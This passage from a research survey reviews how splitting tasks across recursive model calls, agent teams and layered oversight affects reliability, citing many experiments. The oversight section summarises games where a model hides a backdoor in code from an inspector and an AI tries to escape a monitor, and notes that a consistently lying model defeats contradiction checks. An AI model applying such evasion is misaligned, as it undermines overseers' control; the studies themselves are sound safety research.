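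Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also derive conditions under which splitting can help. Suppose the model solves the whole problem directly with probability u. If it splits the problem correctly with probability d, merges the results correctly with probability m, and solves the w subproblems with probabilities q₁ to q_w, the split solution is right with probability

d × m × q₁ × … × q_w.

No factor can be greater than 1, so this product can exceed u only if d × m and every q are greater than u. Suppose u is 60%, d is 98%, m is 95%, and each of four subproblems has a 92% chance of success. Splitting then raises the probability of success from 60% to 67%. If the model split a subproblem again, the additional split and merge would cap its chance of success at 93%, so each of its four parts would need a chance of success above 99.7% to beat the original 92%. In this example, the model should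 stop after one level.

The formula leaves out repairs, although the merging instructions allow the model to fix mistakes in the solutions it receives. If the model had misused a placeholder, for example, a subproblem might read "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The model could catch this at the merge, where it had the parent problem with the full list, and solve the parent problem directly. This only works if the model can solve that problem without splitting it, which is least likely near the root, where the problems are largest. Even with repairs allowed, errors in the leaves often carried over into the parent's solution.

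### Recursive Language Models

Copying all the data into each subproblem is impractical when the input is millions of words long. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) therefore keeps the text outside the model, as a variable in a Python environment. The root model receives the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into slices and sends each slice to another model call with a question about it. A short loop can launch thousands of calls. The code stores the replies and can combine them without the root model reading them all. To count the lines about a topic, for example, models can label the lines and a program can add up the labels, which removes one source of merge errors.

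The user sets a maximum depth. At depth 0, the root model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call models that reply directly, and at depth 2 or 3, the called models can also write code and make further calls. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5 mini, and for Qwen3-Coder, an open model. The last column averages the four tests with equal weight.

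| Model and maximum depth | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting lines | Finding matching pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without the method | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5, 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-5, 1 | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 | 67 |
| GPT-5, 2 | 66 | 92 | 57 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-5, 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder, without the method | 20 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 14 |
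| Qwen3-Coder, 0 | 66 | 46 | 44 | 17 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 1 | 56 | 45 | 48 | 23 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 2 | 54 | 68 | 26 | 19 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 3 | 44 | 69 | 32 | 21 | 41 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model, which needs no decomposition tree. Many of the texts were too long for the models to read. For GPT-5, the first level of calls added ten points on average, and the next two levels together added four. Calls helped most when the answer depended on nearly every line. Without calls, Qwen3-Coder had to label lines by looking for keywords.

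Extra depth did not help Qwen3-Coder on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model often makes syntax errors in its code, and that calls which write their own code repeat the problem at deeper levels. This fits the idea that extra levels help only if each step is reliable enough. But their explanation doesn't account for the same model's gain on document research, where its score rose from 45 to 68, or about 35 more questions out of 150, when the depth limit went from 1 to 2.

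The other tests are smaller. Labelling and counting had 50 questions, so GPT-5's rise from 56 to 58 amounts to one question. Matching pairs had only 20, although the rise from 58 to 76 there is large. The depth limit is only a maximum, so a model allowed three levels can stop after one. The table therefore doesn't show how reliability changes in trees that are actually three levels deep.

Another test suggests that finding a good split is a large part of the difficulty, because the model could carry out suitable splits for many problems where it did not find one itself. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% directly, 51% with one level of recursion, and 66% when Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems. The effect of recursion varied widely by subject. On chess problems, the success rate rose from 37% to 93% without hints. On mathematics, it fell from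 26% to 6% without hints but rose to 32% with them.

### Deeper recursion in other models

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of these tests with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On the easier test, finding a number hidden in a long text, both models scored 100% without recursion. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% with one level of recursion and 70% with two, and Kimi's fell to 90% with either one or two. On the other test, labeling and counting lines, Kimi's score fell from 87% without recursion to 60% with one level and 55% with two. DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 42% with one level, then fell to 34% with two. The 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers but did not put them in the required format.

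Two levels never did better than one in these tests, and they could be very slow. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden number directly and 344.5 seconds with two levels. In one case, the model had to find the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are magic numbers in nuclear physics, which the model had supplied from memory. Perhaps the context was lost because a call further down received the question without the text. The question was also oddly worded, since it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown".

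Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. Some errors were only in formatting, as when Kimi returned a line of Python code that would have printed the answer. The texts for the counting task were also at most half as long as those in the original test, which left less for recursion to improve. Zhang and colleagues had found that their method consistently beat GPT-5 on its own only when texts were longer than about 16,000 tokens.

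Deep trees still have a theoretical advantage. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a fixed number of levels gives a model no more power than repeatedly summarising its own work in a single context. If the depth can grow with the problem, a model with limited memory can solve problems that take exponentially many steps. These results assume that every call is correct, but a tree with exponentially many calls has exponentially many chances for error, so the results of von Neumann and of Hajek and Weller on noisy nodes still matter.

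What a call returns affects which errors its parent can catch. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which each call solves its subproblem in a separate context and returns only the answer. This could protect the parent from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, because the parent's context never includes a long record of earlier mistakes. But the parent also doesn't receive the steps that led to the answer, so, like the crowd workers who received facts without the original documents, it may be unable to detect errors made further down the tree.

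### Losses from cutting up a long text

Xu and colleagues studied simpler trees, in which one manager model merges the results from all the chunks. They found that the best chunk size depends on the task. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on texts of 128,000 tokens. Each score runs from 0 to 1, but the tasks use different measures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

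| Tokens per chunk | Find a number by rank | Answer questions | Summarise | Guess a masked character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Whole text | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

In tasks such as finding the second smallest number in a list, the main obstacle was the length of the input. Splitting the list raised the score from 0.09 to 0.57, well above the 0.33 that GPT-4o, a stronger model, achieved on the whole list. For question answering and summaries, medium-sized chunks worked best. Very small chunks separate facts that belong together and leave the manager model with 128 results to merge, while the models reading very large chunks make more mistakes.

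In the last task, the model reads a script with one character's name hidden and has to identify that character. The clues are spread over many scenes, so splitting the script made the result worse at every chunk size. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens left the score on this task unchanged and, with chunks of 16,000 tokens, lowered the question-answering score from 0.63 to 0.54.

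These scores don't cleanly separate the three sources of loss, because Xu and colleagues could not observe their three ratios directly. Making chunks smaller changes how much context each reader loses, but also how well it reads and how much there is to merge. They tried to isolate the merge by comparing simple instructions with instructions written by a planner model, which gave better results. But the planner also rewrote the readers' instructions. Telling each reader to return the two smallest numbers, for example, corrects a bad split without improving the manager's merging.

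They also argue that splitting has the smaller loss once the text is long enough, where loss is the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score that a system keeps. The argument assumes that a single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the length of the text, and that each extra chunk adds at most a fixed loss. Splitting can still score poorly, because a loss that grows in proportion to length means a score that falls exponentially, as in a tree where every node has to be right. The score can fall more slowly on real tasks, since a mistake in a chunk irrelevant to the answer may do no harm.

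### Merging summaries of summaries

A very long text may produce too many summaries to merge at once, so the model merges them in groups and then merges the results. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) point out that this repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, or details that a model invents. A model that sees only the summaries can't tell invented details from real ones, and later summaries may build on the invented ones.

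In one study, researchers gave the model that merges summaries passages from the original text. In one version, the passages replaced the summaries from the level below. In another, the model revised those summaries using the passages as evidence, and in a third, the summaries cited the passages they relied on. On legal and narrative texts, Llama 3.1 models consistently did better with these passages than when merging summaries alone or summarising the text without splitting it. Revision tended to work best when the passages were important sentences extracted directly from the text.

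This remedy becomes harder to apply near the root. The final merge covers the whole text but has room for only a few passages, so an error can remain if the relevant passage is left out.

### Teams of agents on a fixed budget

The workers in these document experiments mostly read a passage and reply once, whereas agents take many steps, use tools and react to what they find. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of models, team structures and sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computation budget, so each team member had less computation to use than a single agent.

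Two of the structures show what a coordinator adds. Independent agents work without contact, and the system joins their results without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, which is a tree with one level, another agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordination |
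|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides into separate lines of research. One agent could read the news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations. Crafting lost the most because it is a short chain of steps. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The coordinated team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used part of the budget. With a larger budget, the team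 might have lost less.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers teams give. They report that teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Averaging the rates in their table gives a factor of 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for central coordination.

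The statistical analysis also did not establish that amplification caused the teams' failures. Its main effect was not significant once the analysis accounted for other features, such as the amount of communication. The analysis had little chance of finding a significant effect because it used a single amplification value for each of the five structures across all six tasks, which makes it difficult to separate amplification from everything else that differs between the structures. A coordinator does seem to help with lost context. In the logs, agents overlooked facts established earlier in 16% to 25% of cases when working alone, 24% in teams of independent agents, and 8% under a coordinator.

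Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task type for fixing software and command-line work. But when they allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks, they could no longer treat the effect as confirmed. The result that clearly held up was that performance is better on tasks where single agents already do well, as one would expect.

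On the website task, Kim, Gu and colleagues also varied which members of a centrally coordinated team used the stronger model. Teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than the reverse. This suggests caution about giving leaf subtasks to a cheaper model, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini, though the tasks differ. Mixing models for diversity did not reliably help. Centrally coordinated teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members debated each other gained two points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model.

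Planting an error is a more direct way to study how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. When an agent receives messages from several others, repetition makes it more likely to adopt the error. If each of three messages independently had a 30% chance of convincing an agent, at least one would succeed 66% of the time. The agent may treat the messages as three sources that agree, although all of them go back to the same planted statement. An ordinary mistake might spread less easily than one planted in the instructions, since agents have more reason to trust their instructions than a message from another agent.

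## Experiments on recursive oversight

Most of the trees described so far produced answers that someone could compare with a known solution. In recursive oversight, the trees produce judgments that people use to train or approve a model, so a mistake near the leaves can affect everything the model does later.

Researchers count both splitting a task and checking an answer as levels of oversight. When a task is split, people higher up see only the results from below. Checking adds a judge, who can usually still see the original question. Extra checking, unlike extra splitting, creates no new pieces to combine, but the added judge may reject a right answer or approve a wrong one.

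### Judging summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Reading a book took a person more than 12 hours, so having people judge thousands of book summaries would have been too expensive. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then merged the summaries 10 to 13 at a time until one was left, usually after three rounds. It learned from example summaries that people wrote for single steps of this process, and from their choices between pairs of its own summaries. Each of these single-step tasks took a person less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

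People compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarised. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made of summaries, so a faithful summary of false statements could get a top score. To measure the final result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single step, because their scores reflected errors from every level. Over 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5 and over 5% got a 6, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

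Some errors came from lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Other problems were more noticeable in the summaries of whole books. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. A slow build-up of love or resentment can disappear if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

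The model also had to select what to keep without information about what readers would want to know. In a small test, Wu and colleagues gave the model a question about the book at every step of the tree. By their own count, the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This remedy takes a lot of computation because the whole tree has to run again for each question.

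Errors lower in the tree made supervision higher up less reliable too. People agreed less often about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries used as input were less coherent. This may be one reason training on the whole tree worked no better than training on one small part of it, though Wu and colleagues could not rule out other causes, including a bug. They thought letting people consult the original text when the input was confusing might have helped. This was difficult because their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than current models can.

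### Critiques of critiques

If judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique may be easier than writing one, since the critic has already picked out the important steps. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this remains true with more levels of checking.

First, people answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. At the first level of critique, a critic read two people's answers to a question and then gave their own. At the second level, someone read the question, both answers and two critiques before answering. At the third, they also read two critiques of those critiques. In another experiment, a language model produced everything below the last level and a person judged it. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly.

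| Test | Who wrote the earlier levels | No critique | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | People | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Mathematics | People | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Harder English | Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Harder English | Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

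Accuracy rose at every level when people checked other people's work. Part of this improvement came from having more opinions to draw on, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with majority votes that took about as much effort. In all five tests that included a second level, the second level beat a vote among people who had answered alone. But in three of those tests, it beat a vote among first-level critics by less than one question out of 64. The third level, which they tried on two tests, beat the best vote by two or three questions.

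When people checked a model, most of the gain came at the first level, and much of it was due to having a better answer to copy. The larger model alone scored 63% in mathematics and 66% in English, and people who judged its answers beat those scores by about five points in mathematics and two in English. A third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. If these tests also had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, the drops amount to one, three and two questions. These differences are too small to show whether a third level reduces accuracy or has no effect.

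Models checking models gained little from critiques at any level. A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose two answers are each right with probability x, independently, and a critic accepts any verdict they share. If exactly one is right, the critic picks it with probability r. The critic is then right with probability

x + 2x(1 − x)(r − ½).

When r, the chance of picking the right answer from a mixed pair (one right, one wrong), is one half, adding levels doesn't change accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B picked the right answer from a mixed pair 55.5% of the time at the first level and 52.3% at the third. At 55.5%, one level of critique would raise an accuracy of 50% only to about 53%. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. Gemma2 9B corrected 14% of such pairs at the first level, 5% at the second and 3% at the third, perhaps because the questions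 still answered wrongly by then were the hardest.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports more encouraging results for weak critics. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts on answers matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. For all eight models tested, agreement was between 88% and 96%. But agreement includes mistakes that a critic and GPT-5.4 both make, and models often make the same mistakes. High agreement is also easy to reach if nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict.

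### Each model vets a stronger one

In nested oversight, a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted and vets the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a sequence would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- *Mafia*: five villagers try to identify the one killer among them.
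- *Debate*: a judge tries to pick the right side while two debaters argue for opposite answers.
- *Backdoor Code*: one model hides a harmful behaviour in a program, and another inspects the code.
- *Wargames*: an AI system in a fictional company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to prevent this.

Each model received two Elo scores per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. Elo scores, which come from chess, turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

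1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then measured how these scores rise with a model's general ability, for which they used its Elo score on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. To vet a model 400 points above the trusted one in two steps, the trusted model first vets one that is 200 points stronger, and that model vets the target. Every step has to succeed. With n steps, the probability of success is therefore the product of the n separate probabilities,

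p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that they all succeed is qⁿ. Using more steps with smaller gaps makes each step easier, but q has to rise enough to make up for the extra steps. For two steps to beat one, each must have a success probability greater than the square root of the single step's. If a single step works half the time, each of the two smaller steps must work more than 71% of the time.

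The table gives the formula's results for a total gap of 400 points, assuming that both roles' scores rise by one point for each point of general ability. The overseer's advantage is its lead over an opponent of equal general ability.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

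Engels and colleagues found that one step appears best whenever the game favours the opponent. An overseer without an advantage would win at most half its games even if the gap at each step were tiny, so each extra step makes success less likely. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the total gap times (ln 10)/400, or about 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 11.5 for a gap of 2,000.

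Engels and colleagues calculated success rates for the four real games at a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each: 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, general ability helped overseers more than opponents, so wider gaps called for more steps. In Backdoor Code it helped opponents more, and two steps were best only within a limited range of gaps. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them better.

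Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and never had one model vet another that went on to vet a third. Their formula also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step might make later mistakes more or less likely. They treat one game as the entire vetting of a model, but a real overseer could test it many times. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of how hard the problem is and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

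The risk also adds up if developers repeat the procedure. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, as Ord did for agents working on long tasks. If each monthly round of nested oversight had a 1% chance that developers would permanently lose control, the half-life would be about 69 months.

Checking models' output can make it harder to tell how well the models themselves perform. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) simulates layers of AI systems whose mistakes are corrected before the next layer uses their output. The corrected output looks better than the systems themselves, and this effect grows with depth. A rule that used only one of the two measures of quality gave the systems 36% more authority than was warranted. Limited capacity to correct mistakes reduced quality by 0.106 on the paper's scale, while correlated errors reduced it by only 0.008. The simulator was built on the same assumptions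 as the theory it tests, so these results are not evidence that correlated errors matter little in practice.

Two systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

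### Judges who defer to the model

A check adds nothing if the judge just accepts the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how far people do this when they know that a model is usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time before consulting a model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

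Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. When people rejected a wrong answer, they had often caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together information from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lies consistently.

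Their second study came closer to task decomposition. They gave 106 freelancers a model's answer to each of 48 questions and about 20 minutes per question for online research. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by the same model, that they could look up to check its answer. Experts thought at least one item on each list could help expose a wrong answer. Yet people with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

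Confidence and effort are poor measures of oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people who supervise programming agents, separately measures how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect.

Judges also bring their own beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Hearing from a single model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer did not help. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 51% to 58%, was far from statistically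 significant.

Debate was less reliable with models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%.

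In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding judges helped people more than it helped models. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain, even with more judges. Discussion among similar judges could also favour the wrong answer. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

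Disagreement among judges indicates which verdicts to check again, but discussion can also remove this warning sign. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong verdict was unanimous by the third round of debate, and even asking judges to reconsider alone removed most of the disagreement. The paper therefore recommends using an outside check on the first, independent votes. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems in which models judge other models' judgments, concludes that adding such layers has limited value because models share similar biases.

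### When the split loses the question

Splitting the judge's own task can fail even if every subtask is easy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an AI system that divided questions into subtasks for people and then combined their answers. Some questions asked whether an assistant in a conversation was being deceptive. For these, the system created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, which people could answer perfectly without considering whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The system's final answer was wrong on every deception question in all three sets.

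*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that splitting questions into subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension. On logic puzzles, however, the system that split the questions sometimes left out the hardest part. It translated each character's statement into formal logic but created no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. The paper proposes telling the system what kind of question it is splitting and asking people how confident they are in each answer.

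These failures were accidental. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for cases where whoever splits the question wants to hide an error, but they assume that the debaters are arguing about the right question. Ought's claim trees avoided this problem because people wrote the splits.

More splitting can also produce more false alarms. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), five AI critics look for weaknesses in a scientific paper, and each can break a concern down into more specific ones. The system stops after one level of splitting because further levels found only slightly more real weaknesses, and a much smaller share of the reported weaknesses were real. The critics work separately until a final review so that early claims don't crowd out other ideas.

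Some subtasks remain hard to judge however finely people split the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of assessing whether a new AI system is scheming against its developers. One subtask is to decide how far the results of an experiment on a different model, built to study scheming, apply to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong judgment could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting still helps if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

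## What is observed in systems at work

In most experiments, researchers decide how to split a task before the work begins. That is harder in a real project, because people often discover what the subtasks are only by doing some of them. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) followed six online teams, with 22 workers in all, on web development projects that used workflows with tasks fixed in advance. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept workers from changing the plan when the project required it. Suppose a developer finds that a page can't work as designed. The design needs to be revised, but the workflow has no way to return to the design step.

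Retelny and colleagues suspect that fixed workflows can't handle complex work at all, since research on organisations suggests that every sufficiently complex goal requires changes nobody can plan for. Six case studies can't establish that, especially with no teams working without a workflow for comparison. The finding is still notable because the same researchers, with others, had earlier promoted structured crowd work in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, which proposed organising experts through linked tasks and handoffs.

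### Where teams of models fail

The largest early study of failures in teams of language models is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Expert annotators read 150 traces (logs of what the agents wrote and did) and derived 14 types of failure from them. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

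| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

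Withholding information accounts for 0.85% of failures in these data, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. The method probably misses many cases of lost context. Annotators can see an agent ignore a message, but they have no message to find when no agent passes on a fact. The omission may show up only as a repeated step or a wrong answer.

Many of the systems had checkers, but their checks were often superficial. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, the agent checking a chess program made sure that the code compiled but did not test whether the game followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%. A redesign that sent work back to earlier agents until one agent confirmed that it satisfied every review raised the rate to 41%, so ChatDev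 still failed on most of the tasks. Retelny and colleagues' teams often had no such way to send work back.

The percentages in the table depend on difficult judgments. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted failures into categories based on Cemri and colleagues' types, with a kappa of only 0.62. In 74% of cases, all three picked the same point in the trace as the source of the failure. The list of types also depends on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on research papers and on problems in GitHub projects, and distinguishes 65 types. By its count, 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types missing from the earlier list. Among 50 cases that the researchers inspected individually, the share was 78%.

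Other studies describe failures like those of the crowds in the bomb plot experiment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a pipeline that gave a confident forecast because its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context. The types of failure it describes include distortion of a task's scope and delegation without integration, which it compares to ignoring another agent's input.

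Adding an adviser can also create new failures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents fixing software could consult a stronger model. When an agent did not choose when to consult, it often ignored the advice. Failures in checking remained common in every arrangement.

Studies that start from failed runs can't show how many errors do no harm. *MASIF* (2026) therefore also looks at errors in successful runs, and at whether later steps absorb them or pass them on. This approach could show how often models fix errors by accident.

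### Should agents share their whole context?

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that splitting work among agents makes it unreliable. *Cognition / Devin* summarises his two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, because a short description of a subtask leaves out what other agents have already decided. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, which can conflict. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells his example, in which agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent draws a background in the style of Super Mario and another makes a photorealistic bird, so the two parts don't match even though each is done competently.

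Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported success with splitting tasks in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent splits a research question, subagents search in parallel, and the lead combines their findings. According to ZenML, a company that collects case studies, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own research tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had been sceptical of such systems until he read Anthropic's account.

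However, the comparison did not hold computation constant. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the team used about 15 times as many. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. When Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, the teams did better on some tasks and worse on others.

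Anthropic also reported cases where the lead agent split a task badly. In one, it gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's remedy was to give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries, which is a limited form of sharing context.

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, pointed out that teams of agents that mainly read are easier to build than teams that mainly write. This explains much of the disagreement. Two agents that read the same source waste some effort, but if they write parts of the same program under different assumptions, someone has to undo one of the parts, as with the two cuts in Soylent that did not match.

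Both companies have since moved closer to each other's position. By September 2025, according to an account on jxnl.co, Cognition accepted subagents that only read, but insisted that a user should feel they are talking to "one continuous decision maker". eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) reports that a follow-up in 2026 allows extra agents to research or review as long as only one writes.

Anthropic now advises developers to start with a single agent. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams with separate agents for planning, execution and review that lost context at every handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work. It recommends several agents in only three situations, one of which is when subtasks can run in parallel. Yet Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, gained agent teams in February 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a lead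 agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that coordinate with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

### A program that checks every node

Large proofs written in 2026 did not follow Cognition's rule of a single writer. In August, dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995. The agents' task was to formalise it, which means writing it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. They used Lean, a programming language made for this purpose.

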